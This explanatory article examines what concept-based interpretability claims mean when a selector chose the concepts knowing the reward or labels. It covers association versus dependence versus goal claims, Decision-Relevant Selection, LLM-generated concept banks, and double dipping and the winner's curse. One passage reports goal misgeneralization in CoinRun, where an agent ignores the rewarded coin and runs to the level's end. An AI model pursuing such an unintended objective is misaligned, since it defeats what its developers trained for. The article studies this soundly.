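# Interpretability claims when an AI chose the concepts knowing the objective

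## What is being claimed when an explanation names the concepts behind an AI's behavior?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what trained systems have learned and why they behave as they do. Many of its explanations are behavior claims, which attribute what a system does to a few properties that a person can recognize, such as "the ball is moving left" in a video game or "there is a bone spur" in an X-ray. Researchers used to choose these properties mostly by hand. Now an algorithm or a language model often chooses them, frequently with access to the objective, meaning the reward function, labels, or data on people's preferences that developers used to train the system.

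An AI that knows the objective can choose concepts that line up with it, whether or not the system being explained uses them. How much doubt this casts on an explanation depends on what is being claimed, since the same sentence about a ball moving left can be meant as a weak claim or a much stronger one.

### Concepts, agents and rewards

Here, a concept is a human-readable property that an input or a situation either has or lacks. The field also uses the word more widely. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a name for it. A concept bank is the full list of candidates a selector chooses from. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, built a bank for the video game Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball back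 and forth. They turned quantities such as the paddle's height and the ball's speed into 228 yes-or-no concepts, in the style of "Paddle Y > 0".

A system that plays Pong usually learns by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field, defines the standard terms. The learner, or agent, takes actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the current state of the world is. In Pong, the reward might be 1 when the opponent misses the ball and −1 when the agent does. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its action in each state. An episode is one complete game, and the return is the total reward over that game, sometimes with later rewards counting for less.

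The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy from then on. If the ball is dropping toward the lower edge and the paddle is slightly too high, "down" might have a Q-value of 0.8 and "up" a Q-value of −0.6. While the ball is moving away, all the actions have nearly the same Q-value, because the agent still has time to recover from any of them.

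Some developers build concepts into the system. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts from its input, then computes its output from those predictions alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. One part of the network, g, estimates ten clinical variables from the image x, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another part, f, receives only these estimates and outputs a severity grade, so the prediction is f(g(x)).

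Most systems have no such layer, and their activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites these activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will stand for one thing. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE with 16,384 features on a layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. One of its features responds to pieces of symbolic mathematics, such as "matrix", "rows" and "theta".

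Features come without names, and usually a language model supplies them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure in which the language model reads sample texts from across a feature's range of activation and writes a short description. The model then uses only that description to predict where the feature is active in other texts. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and true activity. A high score means that the description fits the feature, but the score does not measure whether the feature has any effect in the network.

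### Four claims that pass for one

Phrases such as "the agent relies on" or "its behavior is driven by" can cover at least four claims:

- Association: the concept tends to go together with reward or with certain actions. The agent wins more in games where the ball spends more time moving left.
- Sufficiency: a set of concepts is enough to predict the actions. Anyone who has the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about the screen can tell which way the paddle will go.
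- Dependence: the action would change if the concept changed and everything else stayed as it was. Reverse the ball's direction, and the paddle moves differently.
- Goal: the system acts in order to bring the concept about. The agent steers play so that the ball will move left.

Association is the easiest claim to establish and implies the least. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* recounts a finding by Movva and colleagues that the SAE feature "mentions being surprised or shocked" predicts engagement with news. This finding is about texts and readers, not an AI system's decisions. Nagilla and colleagues come closer to explaining an AI's behavior, since their features separate a model's high-reward answers from its low-reward ones. But they trace most of the separation to whether an answer was complete and well formed, and they do not claim that the features cause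 the reasoning.

Sufficiency is a stronger claim, but it too can hold for concepts that a system ignores. *AnyBottle* (2026) presents a method that aims directly for sufficiency. In each round, it finds the inputs on which a concept-based model differs most from an opaque "teacher" model, then adds concepts for the parts of those inputs that the teacher uses and the current concepts miss. A short list of concepts that reproduces the teacher's outputs is a useful summary of them, but it may not describe how the teacher produces them. In Pong, if the opponent's paddle follows the ball closely, the paddle's height will predict the agent's moves about as well as the ball's height does, whichever of the two the agent's network uses.

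Koh and colleagues measured the same gap on knee X-rays. Their best bottleneck models graded severity with a typical error of 0.418, against 0.441 for a standard network without a concept layer, so the ten clinical concepts suffice for the task. But when they used a simple linear readout to recover those concepts from the standard network, the error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 in the bottleneck models. A network can evidently do the task about equally well without holding the concepts in an easily readable form.

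Testing a claim that a model's output depends on a concept requires an intervention. In a bottleneck model that grades arthritis, an experimenter can overwrite the estimate for "bone spur" and see how the grade changes. Koh and colleagues point out that this changes the concept inside the model, not the patient's knee. They give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. The model's grade can depend on its estimate of swelling even though inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not cause arthritis. The estimate also has to match the real concept. If the number labeled "bone spur" actually tracks an image artifact, overwriting it reveals little about bone spurs. In systems without a bottleneck, researchers have to change activations directly, and Barez and colleagues use such interventions to distinguish causal claims about a network from correlational ones.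 They add that a successful intervention may have found only one of several places where the network represents the concept.

An action can depend on a concept without being correlated with it. Suppose an agent jumps when exactly one of two concepts holds, and each holds half the time, independently of the other. Neither concept alone is correlated with jumping, yet changing either one always changes the action. A selector that ranks concepts one at a time by their correlation with the action would rank both no higher than irrelevant concepts.

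Claims about goals are the most far-reaching, because they imply something about situations nobody has yet observed. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, here the coin, from the behavioral objective, which the agent's behavior appears to serve. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same outcome in a replication.

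In CoinRun's training levels, "the agent is at the coin" correlated perfectly with reward, and a selector with access to the reward would have ranked it at the top. But it was wrong as an account of what the agent was after. Showing that an agent's behavior depends on a concept doesn't reveal its goal either. A CoinRun agent's jumps may well depend on "an enemy is ahead" without the agent seeking out enemies.

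*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "estimand/claim mismatch" for cases where someone measures one quantity but makes a claim about another. Its example is treating a simple classifier's ability to read a concept off a network's activations as evidence that the network computes that concept.

### How a selector can know the objective

The most direct way to use the objective when choosing concepts is to compute with rewards or Q-values. Decision-Relevant Selection, the algorithm of Raman and colleagues, does this by looking for concepts that distinguish the states in which the agent's actions have different Q-values.

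A selector can also start from features formed without the objective and filter them by their link to labels or returns. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the usual recipe, which goes back to Movva and colleagues. An SAE turns each text into a list of feature activations, a statistical model keeps the features that best predict the outcome, and a language model names each of these by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that do not activate it. Nagilla and colleagues use the reward twice, first to choose which texts the SAE trains on and then to decide which features count as discriminative. Filtering is optional, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) keeps SAE features whether or not they predict the outcome and tests the whole large set.

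The selector can also be a language model given a description of the task. It can propose visible properties that distinguish a crow from a raven, or facts that matter in Pong, before it has processed any of the study's data. *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (2026) surveys several such systems. In one of them, LaBo, a language model generates candidate concepts and a further step keeps a varied subset that discriminates well between the classes. Another, BC-LLM, uses a language model to guide a Bayesian search for concepts. As LaBo shows, these ways of selecting concepts are easy to combine, so a pipeline may use the objective twice, first as a description given to the language model and then as a numerical score for choosing among the concepts it generates.

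### Two hundred concepts and four hundred episodes

In a constructed example, an agent plays a game like Pong. The bank has 200 candidate concepts, close in size to the Pong bank of Raman and colleagues, and the data are recordings of 400 episodes with the states, actions and return of each. A table with 400 rows and 200 columns lists the fraction of each episode during which each concept held, and an extra column lists the returns. A selector picks a handful of concepts from this table, and an explanation then presents them as the ones behind the agent's play.

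Suppose that, across 400 episodes, time spent with "the ball is moving left" has a correlation of 0.12 with the return. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The p-value, about 0.016 here, is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if the true correlation were zero and the calculation's other assumptions held. Many fields call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which with 400 episodes requires a correlation of roughly 0.1 or more in either direction.

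A 95% confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, in this case about 0.02 to 0.22. If researchers drew many fresh samples of 400 episodes and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true correlation, a percentage called the coverage. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that coverage describes a long run of intervals from valid applications of the procedure, never a single interval. People often misread the 95% as the probability that one particular interval contains the true value, and the p-value as the probability that the concept is irrelevant. Both mistakes are common even among people with advanced statistical training, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies.

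Greenland and colleagues point out that the calculation assumes, among other things, that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. A selector violates this assumption if it keeps the concepts that correlate best with the returns and those concepts are then tested on the same 400 episodes.

### Two senses of overstated confidence

Confidence in an explanation is too high, in one sense, when the reported error rate is lower than the true one. Suppose none of the 200 concepts is related to the return, and the selector reports the one with the smallest p-value. The stated risk of a false alarm is 5%, but the real risk is far higher because the search had 200 chances to find a lucky correlation. Similarly, a nominal 95% interval for the selected concept can have coverage well below 95%. Statisticians use the term "double dipping" for choosing and testing a hypothesis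 on the same data.

In the other sense, confidence in a claim is overstated when the test was so easy that the claim would probably have passed even if it were false. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) holds that data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with them and would very probably not have passed so well had it been false. Suppose the claim is that the CoinRun agent pursues the coin, and the test is whether it reaches the coin in 400 ordinary training levels. It does so reliably. Every error rate in the report may be correct, and 400 new levels of the same type would confirm the result. But an agent that just runs to the right would also have passed, so the test gives almost no reason to prefer one account over the other.

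The two senses overlap because a search through 200 concepts is a test that at least one was likely to pass, but they require different fixes. In Mayo's account, correct error rates are necessary but not sufficient for a severe test. A statistical correction for the search can make an association claim about "the ball is moving left" credible, but a claim about dependence or goals requires testing the AI in a situation where the rival accounts predict different behavior, such as a level with the coin in the middle.

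Some statisticians reject the idea that error rates should count after the data have been collected. Mayo argues against van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who measure evidence by the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. This ratio is the same whether someone fixed the hypothesis beforehand or found it by searching the data. Mayo objects that a search can have a high probability of finding a better-fitting hypothesis even when the null hypothesis is true. A Bayesian can reply that the prior probabilities should account for the search, so that a concept picked from 200 candidates gets a lower prior than one that a theory singled out in advance. On either view, a reader of the explanation needs to know how many candidates the search covered.

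## How do AI systems choose concepts using the reward?

Decision-Relevant Selection, the algorithm of Raman and colleagues, searches a concept bank for the best set of k concepts, where the user chooses k. A bank of 12 concepts contains 220 sets of three. The Pong bank has 228 concepts and contains more than 10⁵⁴ sets of 57, the size used in the main experiment. The Q-values that guide this search come from an agent that has already learned the task.

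### From Q-values to groups of states

The algorithm treats two states as far apart if some action is worth much more in one than in the other. The Q-distance is the largest such gap:

D(s, s′) = max over actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

In the earlier Pong state, "down" is worth 0.8 and "up" is worth −0.6, and these values are swapped in another state where the paddle is too low. The Q-distance between the two states is 1.4, and an agent that can't tell them apart will go the wrong way in one of them.

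The Q-distance can be just as large when the same action is best in both states. If "down" is worth 0.8 and "up" 0.6 in one state, and "down" is worth −0.6 and "up" −0.8 in another, "down" is better in both, but the distance is again 1.4. The states differ in how much reward the agent can expect, so a concept that separates them is related to the reward but doesn't help the agent choose between "up" and "down". Raman and colleagues use this stricter measure because their performance guarantee requires states in the same group to have similar Q-values, not just the same best action.

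Two states are in the same group if they agree on every chosen concept. The abstraction error ε is the largest Q-distance between two states in the same group, so a small ε means that the concepts separate states whose Q-values differ a lot.

### A ring of four states

Raman and colleagues illustrate the idea with four states, numbered 1 to 4 and arranged in a ring. The agent can step left, step right or stay. Each step earns a reward of 1 if it begins in state 1 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The agent can use only one concept, either "the number is even" or "the number is divisible by three". They report a value of 9.5 for the first concept and 9.1 for the second. Both values follow if the agent is equally likely to start in any state and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so that a reward shrinks by a tenth for each step of delay.

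With the parity concept, the agent stays in odd states and moves in even ones. Staying forever in a rewarding state is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With the other concept, the agent recognizes state 3 and stays there, but it has to take the same action in states 1, 2 and 4, so its best option is to keep moving in one direction, say right, until it reaches state 3.

| Starting state | Value with "even" | Value with "divisible by three" |
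|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19 |
| Average | 38/4 = 9.5 | 36.29/4 ≈ 9.07 |

The second agent can't distinguish state 1 from state 2, so it walks away from a reward in state 1. It still collects about 95% of the best possible return, so a high return is weak evidence that a set of concepts captures the structure of a problem.

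Raman and colleagues derive from a 2016 theorem by Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman that an agent limited to the chosen concepts loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value, whichever state it starts from. In the ring, grouping states by parity puts 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The Q-values within each pair are identical, so ε is 0 and the bound is correctly 0. Grouping by divisibility by three puts states 1 and 2 together. Staying once and then acting optimally has a value of 10 in state 1 and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 in state 2, so ε is 1.9 and the bound is 2 × 1.9/0.01 = 380. But no agent in this ring can lose more than 10, and the actual loss is never above 0.9. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, the formula multiplies ε by 20,000. Unless ε is very close to zero, the bound is little help in judging a set of concepts.

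### The search and what it sees

To find a good set, the algorithm solves an optimization problem with two kinds of yes-or-no variable. One records whether each concept is in the set. The other, Y(s, s′), is 1 if the set tells states s and s′ apart. The algorithm minimizes the total Q-distance of the pairs that remain confused:

minimize Σ D(s, s′) × (1 − Y(s, s′))

In the ring, parity leaves a total of 0 and divisibility by three leaves 1.9 + 1.9 + 0 = 3.8, so the algorithm picks parity. The solution has to meet these conditions:

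- The set contains at most k concepts.
- Y(s, s′) can be 1 only if at least one chosen concept differs between the two states.
- Among pairs of states in which the trained agent acts differently, the set must separate at least a fraction ρ.
- A pair can count as separated only if every pair with a larger Q-distance does too.

Raman and colleagues prove that, with the last condition and ρ set to zero, the solution has the smallest ε any k concepts can achieve. In their experiments they dropped that condition and set ρ to 0.75, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the version they tested. Dropping the condition can change which set is chosen. Suppose one set confuses a single pair at distance 5, and another confuses ten pairs at distance 1. Without the condition, the method chooses the first set, whose total is 5 rather than 10, although the second has the smaller ε. The bound on lost value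 still holds for the chosen set, but with that set's own ε.

A game has too many states to list, so Raman and colleagues sampled them from 200,000 steps of play by the trained agent. They merged states with the same value for every concept in the bank, which left 1,951 distinct states in Pong. A separate neural network estimated the Q-values. If its estimates are off by at most δ, the minimum ε that the theory guarantees rises by at most 4δ. The selector used the concept values of the states this agent visited, the estimated Q-values there and the agent's actions, so states that the agent never reaches have no influence. If someone had applied the method to CoinRun's training levels, every sampled state would have come from a level with the coin at the right-hand end.

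### What the new policies showed

Raman and colleagues tested the algorithm in five environments: CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart; MiniGrid, where it must get a key before it can use a door; Pong; Boxing; and Glucose, a simulated diabetes patient who needs insulin. The banks for CartPole and MiniGrid had 12 and 44 concepts, far fewer than Pong's. In the main comparison, the algorithm chose a quarter of the bank, and the researchers then trained a new policy that received only those concepts. They repeated each experiment with six random seeds.

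The results were compared with those of three simpler ways to choose concepts. One picks concepts at random. Another, the variance method, picks the concepts whose presence varies most across states. Only the third, the greedy method, uses the Q-values. It favors concepts that divide the states into two groups, those with the concept and those without it, so that Q-values are similar within each group.

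When the policies received the true concept values, those built on Decision-Relevant Selection beat the best alternative by 159% in CartPole, 44% in Glucose, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing, measured on a reward scale from 0 to 100. They did poorly in Pong. When neural networks had to estimate the concepts from the screen, however, the algorithm and a variant that allows for estimation errors both reached the best possible result in Pong. The paper's explanation is that the selected concepts are better able to exploit uncertainty. But the theory describes the case of perfect concept values, so it should work best with the true values, which is where the policies did poorly in Pong.

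The choice of settings may also have inflated some of the results. Raman and colleagues compared several values of ρ, and versions with and without the dropped condition, in CartPole and MiniGrid. They then report gains in these two environments, among others, and the largest gain is in one of the two.

All these figures are rewards earned by newly trained policies. They support the claim that the selected concepts are sufficient for a new agent to learn to do well. The new policy's decisions depend only on those concepts, since it has no other input. The original agent, whose Q-values guided the selection, was not restricted to those concepts, and the experiments did not test which concepts it uses.

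Explanations of why a set of concepts works are interpretations. In MiniGrid, the algorithm picked on average three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces, while the variance and greedy methods left these concepts out. Raman and colleagues conclude that knowing this direction is critical for training effective policies. That is plausible, but the sets also differed in other concepts, which may explain part of the gap in reward.

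A further experiment suggests that concept selection reflects the task more than the agent. In MiniGrid, the algorithm's concepts still led to optimal performance when the original agent had trained for only 100,000 steps. If a barely trained agent and an expert lead to equally useful concepts, the usefulness of those concepts is weak evidence of how either agent makes decisions.

The last test used bird photographs, with species labels in place of Q-values. Two photographs are at distance 1 if they show different species and at distance 0 otherwise. The dataset comes with 312 concepts, of which most earlier work uses a manually selected 112. When set to choose 112 concepts, Decision-Relevant Selection and the variance method both picked exactly the same ones as the manual selection. The variance method ignores the labels, so this match with human choices doesn't show that choosing by relevance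 to decisions helped. With 80 concepts, the algorithms came within 0.6% of the manual set's performance.

### Asking a language model for the concepts

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-3 to write the concept bank for image classifiers. For each class, GPT-3 received the class name and requests to list its most important recognizable features, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. The prompts also included two examples of good answers, the same for every dataset, but no images.

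After removing long or repetitive concepts and those too similar to a class name, Oikarinen and colleagues used the training images, without their class labels, to discard concepts that hardly appeared in them. They also dropped concepts that they could not match to the classifier's internal features. They used the class labels last, to fit an output layer that gives each class only 25 to 35 nonzero weights. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, the bank held 4,505 concepts, so the labels determined which 1% or less would count for each class. The method is called "label-free" because nobody has to label the concepts, but the explanation a user reads still depends heavily on the class labels.

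*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) still uses the first two prompts almost unchanged with GPT-4, which also sorts the class names into broader categories.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced the LaBo method. GPT-3 received only class names, placed in five sentence templates, and wrote 500 sentences about each class. A separate algorithm then used the labeled training images to choose 50 concepts per class. It favored concepts that matched images from only a few classes, according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. It also favored sets that covered the range of candidate concepts.

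Yang and colleagues measured how much this second step contributes by replacing it with a random draw from GPT-3's candidates. Average accuracy over 11 datasets fell from 63.0% to 59.2% with one training image per class, but only from 85.7% to 85.1% with all the training images. With enough data, many different lists of concepts give nearly the same accuracy, so the accuracy of one list is little reason to think its concepts are the ones that matter.

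Choosing concepts by labels may have made their names less trustworthy. Annotators looked at the ten images that CLIP matched most strongly to each concept and marked the ones the concept described. Averaged over the datasets, they accepted 14.1% of the images for LaBo's concepts and 22.5% for randomly chosen ones, although LaBo did better on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues suggest that selection favors more specific concepts, which CLIP finds harder to recognize.

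Newer systems return the results to the language model. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 receives the label names and some labeled examples, then proposes ten yes-or-no features of a text. It can revise them up to 15 times, and each time it receives the examples the classifier got wrong, how often each feature occurs in each class and how much accuracy changes without it. Across three datasets, the final lists kept one, two and three of the original ten features, so they would give a reader a largely different account of the task. Average accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 63.8%, and it fell slightly on news topics.

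People can also choose the concepts and leave only the labeling to a language model. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, for a model that predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. They picked ten concepts, including helpfulness, honesty and verbosity, and GPT-4o labeled the answers on each one. These concepts reflect what the researchers thought matters to human judges.

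### Objects and predicates for agents

Some reinforcement learning systems give the language model very little information. In *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 received the task "Open the microwave door" and a request for the objects to interact with, but no images, rewards or behavior. It answered with the microwave door handle. A second model then marked the handle in the robot's camera images, and the robot's policy learned to reproduce these markings. The policy also received extra reward where its markings were still poor, which encouraged it to explore around the handle. If a researcher later found that the policy represents the handle, this would not be a discovery, because the policy was trained to represent it.

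In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), the language model receives a task description and the documentation for RLang, a language for writing advice to agents. For some kinds of advice, the prompt also includes predicate functions. The model writes features such as "key ahead" and a policy that uses them. The researchers watch the policy play and, if it fails, describe the failure in words and ask for a new version. The model never receives a numerical reward, but its later versions draw on evidence about what works.

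*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward to change what concepts mean. Given a description of an Atari game, its relevant features and its objective, GPT-4o or Claude wrote initial code definitions of predicates such as "left of the ladder". A language model also wrote the rules that use these predicates to choose actions. Training then adjusted the definitions to earn more reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the originals. In a simplified version of Kangaroo, agents with the original definitions scored 1,112 (GPT-4o) and 910 (Claude). With adjusted definitions they scored 3,540 and 3,625, close to the 3,683 of an agent with expert-written definitions.

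Performance improved as the definitions moved away from the language model's versions, but some definitions ended up wrong. In some runs, "on the ladder" responded mainly at the top platform, even when the ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top earns so much reward. "Left of the ladder" sometimes responded to a ladder on another platform. The rules still used the same words, so a person reading them would have misunderstood what the agent was checking.

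The systems given the most information about the objective receive feedback on how well earlier proposals performed. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) searched for short programs that decide what a language-model agent remembers during a task. GPT-5.6 Luna proposed the programs using records of the agent acting with earlier programs and with its full history, along with written feedback on what had gone wrong. For one family of household tasks, the resulting program tracks the agent's location, the places it has searched and a few other facts. With this program, the agent succeeded on 96% of tasks held back from the search, using 82 input tokens (pieces of text) per step, compared with 100% and 281 tokens when it had its full history.

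Unlike Raman and colleagues, Chittepu and colleagues kept the agent fixed, so they could test their selection without training a new one. But they required only that the agent succeed about as often as before, and deliberately allowed its behavior to change. Its new memory therefore contains enough information for success, but the agent may have relied on other information when it had its full history. There is stronger evidence about what the agent used when it had the new memory. For seven of the eight groups of remembered facts, hiding that group alone significantly reduced success, by up to 36.1 percentage points.

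*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes both the observations an agent receives and the reward it learns from. The researchers gave the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a description of the task, the most successful programs so far, and recent failures with their error messages. A search produced 30 candidates, and the researchers scored each full candidate by training new agents with three random seeds and measuring how often they succeeded. Scores from so few seeds are noisy, so the top score among 30 candidates was probably due in part to luck. They therefore trained agents on the winning program again, with ten seeds, and reported those results instead.

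## How much does choosing and testing on the same data inflate the evidence?

A correlation measured in 400 episodes is the true correlation plus an error that depends on which episodes the researchers happened to record. A selector that keeps the concept with the highest measured correlation tends to pick one whose error makes it look better than it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Testing the chosen concept on the same 400 episodes is double dipping, because the error that helped it get chosen is then counted as evidence for it.

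Concern about choosing and testing hypotheses on the same data dates back to at least 1949, when the economist Tjalling Koopmans observed that researchers "constantly take hints from the data" about which hypotheses to test (quoted in Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026, *Inference conditional on selection*). In 1992 the statistician Leo Breiman called the practice "a quiet scandal".

### The best of 200 unrelated concepts

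Suppose the 200 concepts in the constructed example are all unrelated to the return and independent of one another. With 400 episodes, each measured correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√400 = 0.05. Dividing a correlation by 0.05 gives its z-score. Any one concept has a 5% chance of a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96, which means a p-value below 0.05.

The probability that all 200 concepts miss this threshold is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. The search will almost surely find at least one "significant" concept, and on average ten.

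The strongest of the 200 correlations stays below a given value only if all 200 do. For this to happen half the time, each must stay below that value with probability 0.5^(1/200) ≈ 0.9965. The median p-value of the strongest correlation is therefore 1 − 0.9965 ≈ 0.0035, which corresponds to a z-score of about 2.9 and a correlation of about 0.15 in absolute value.

In 400 fresh episodes, the winning concept behaves like any other unrelated concept. Its correlation is as likely to be negative as positive, and its absolute value averages 0.05 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.04.

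The concept "the ball is moving left" had a correlation of 0.12 and a p-value of 0.016, which is fairly good evidence if it was the only concept anyone tested. But a search through 200 unrelated concepts has a 96% chance of finding one that looks at least as good.

Larger banks produce stronger accidents, although the growth is slow:

| Unrelated concepts searched | Chance that at least one has p < 0.05 | Typical strongest correlation in 400 episodes | Its p-value |
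|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 46% | 0.10 | 0.056 |
| 44 | 90% | 0.12 | 0.016 |
| 200 | over 99.99% | 0.15 | 0.0035 |
| 4,505 | almost 100% | 0.19 | 0.00015 |
| 16,384 | almost 100% | 0.20 | 0.00004 |

The CartPole bank had 12 concepts, the MiniGrid bank had 44, the ImageNet bank of Oikarinen and colleagues had 4,505, and the SAE of Nagilla and colleagues had 16,384 features. Recording more episodes shrinks chance correlations but doesn't change their typical p-values. With 40,000 episodes, the strongest of 200 unrelated concepts would typically have a correlation of only 0.015 but still a p-value of 0.0035.

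The problem is worse when an explanation names several concepts, as most do. The ten strongest of the 200 concepts have an average squared correlation with return of about 0.014. For independent concepts, the squared correlations roughly add up, so a weighted sum of the ten accounts for about 14% of the variation in return, a correlation of 0.37. In fresh episodes, the same weighted sum has an average correlation of zero with return.

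### When concepts overlap

Real concepts are rarely independent. In Raman and colleagues' Pong bank, many concepts are different thresholds on the same quantity, and "Paddle Y > 0" and "Paddle Y > 0.1" will have the same value in most states.

When concepts overlap, a search has fewer independent chances of a false alarm. In the extreme case where the 200 concepts are 20 groups of ten exact duplicates, the chance of at least one false alarm falls to 64%, and the strongest correlation is typically 0.11 instead of 0.15. But the average number of false alarms is still ten, because each group that correlates by chance adds ten of them. So if ten overlapping concepts about the paddle all correlate with the return, they may all reflect the same chance correlation.

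If the selector fits several concepts together, overlap between them can instead give it more coefficients to choose from. *Valid Post-Selection Inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) explains that a predictor's coefficient depends on which other predictors are in the model. In its example, younger people are less likely than older people to buy a high-tech gadget overall, but more likely to buy it than older people with the same income. A bank of 12 overlapping concepts can produce up to 12 × 2¹¹ = 24,576 different coefficients, one for each concept in each possible model that includes it, compared with only 12 if the concepts are uncorrelated in the data.

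Berk and colleagues also count informal choices as selection, such as dropping a variable after looking at a plot or deciding afterwards that one of two similar variables is enough. By the same reasoning, a language model that revises its features after reading the classifier's mistakes is selecting too, even if it never computes a correlation.

### Strong signals survive selection

The winner's curse matters much less when one candidate's true value is far higher than the rest. Neufeld and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, each measured with normally distributed error (standard deviation 1). Ninety-nine had a true value of 0, and the other had a true value of 0 (no signal), 3.5 (medium) or 7 (strong). In each of 2,000 datasets per setting, they picked the candidate with the highest measurement and computed an ordinary 90% interval for its true value.

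They ran similar simulations for two other kinds of selection. In one, an algorithm called a regression tree split the data into two groups, and the interval was for the mean of the group with the higher average. In the other, an algorithm sorted the data into two clusters, and the interval was for the difference between them on one variable. The table gives the share of intervals that contained the true value, which should be 90%:

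| What the data selected | No signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of 100 candidates | 0.85% | 77.9% | 88.8% |
| Group with the higher average | 35.8% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Two clusters | 37.0% | 85.8% | 90.6% |

A short calculation gives a figure close to the simulation's 0.85%. An ordinary 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the measurement. When every true value is zero, the winner's interval contains the true value only if the highest of the 100 measurements is below 1.645 standard deviations. The probability of that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

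In the example with 400 episodes, one standard deviation of sampling error is a correlation of about 0.05, so the medium and strong signals correspond to true correlations of roughly 0.18 and 0.35. A concept with a true correlation of 0.35 would almost always have a higher measured correlation than 99 unrelated ones. Because its selection barely depends on the errors, the interval is nearly as reliable as if someone had named the concept in advance.

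The exaggeration also shrinks as the true correlation grows. Suppose a selector keeps concepts whose measured correlation is positive and has a p-value below 0.05. When a concept with a true correlation of 0.05 passes, its measured correlation will average about 0.125, two and a half times the true value. When a concept with a true correlation of 0.20 passes, the average is about 0.20.

A reader who knows how many concepts were tried can judge whether luck could explain the best one's correlation. In 400 episodes, the best of 200 unrelated concepts would typically show a correlation of 0.15, but a correlation of 0.4 would be far too large to attribute to luck.

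Intervals with good average coverage can still fail badly in some cases. In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, the best candidate had a true value of 4 and all the others had a true value of zero. The ordinary intervals contained the winner's true value 85% of the time overall, but 94% of the time when the best candidate won and never when another one did, which happened in roughly one dataset in eleven. A candidate with a true value of zero can beat one with a true value of 4 only if its measurement is far too high by chance, and then its interval lies entirely above zero. In an interpretability study, the researcher would then be wrong about which concept matters and about how strongly the chosen concept correlates with the return.

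### Errors in the Q-values

Selection can mislead even when it doesn't use correlations or p-values. Decision-Relevant Selection searches for concepts with a small abstraction error ε, but it has to compute that error from estimated Q-values. It may choose a set of concepts because the set's estimated error is smaller than its true error.

Suppose that every estimated Q-value is within δ of the true one. The possible error in ε then follows in three steps:

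- For each action, the gap between two states is the difference between two Q-values. Each may be off by δ, so the estimated gap may be off by 2δ.
- The Q-distance is the largest of these gaps over all actions. If no gap is off by more than 2δ, the largest one isn't either.
- The abstraction error is the largest Q-distance over all pairs of confused states, so by the same argument its estimate, ε̂, is off by at most 2δ.

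For the chosen set, therefore, ε ≤ ε̂ + 2δ. The true error can be as much as 2δ larger than the estimate.

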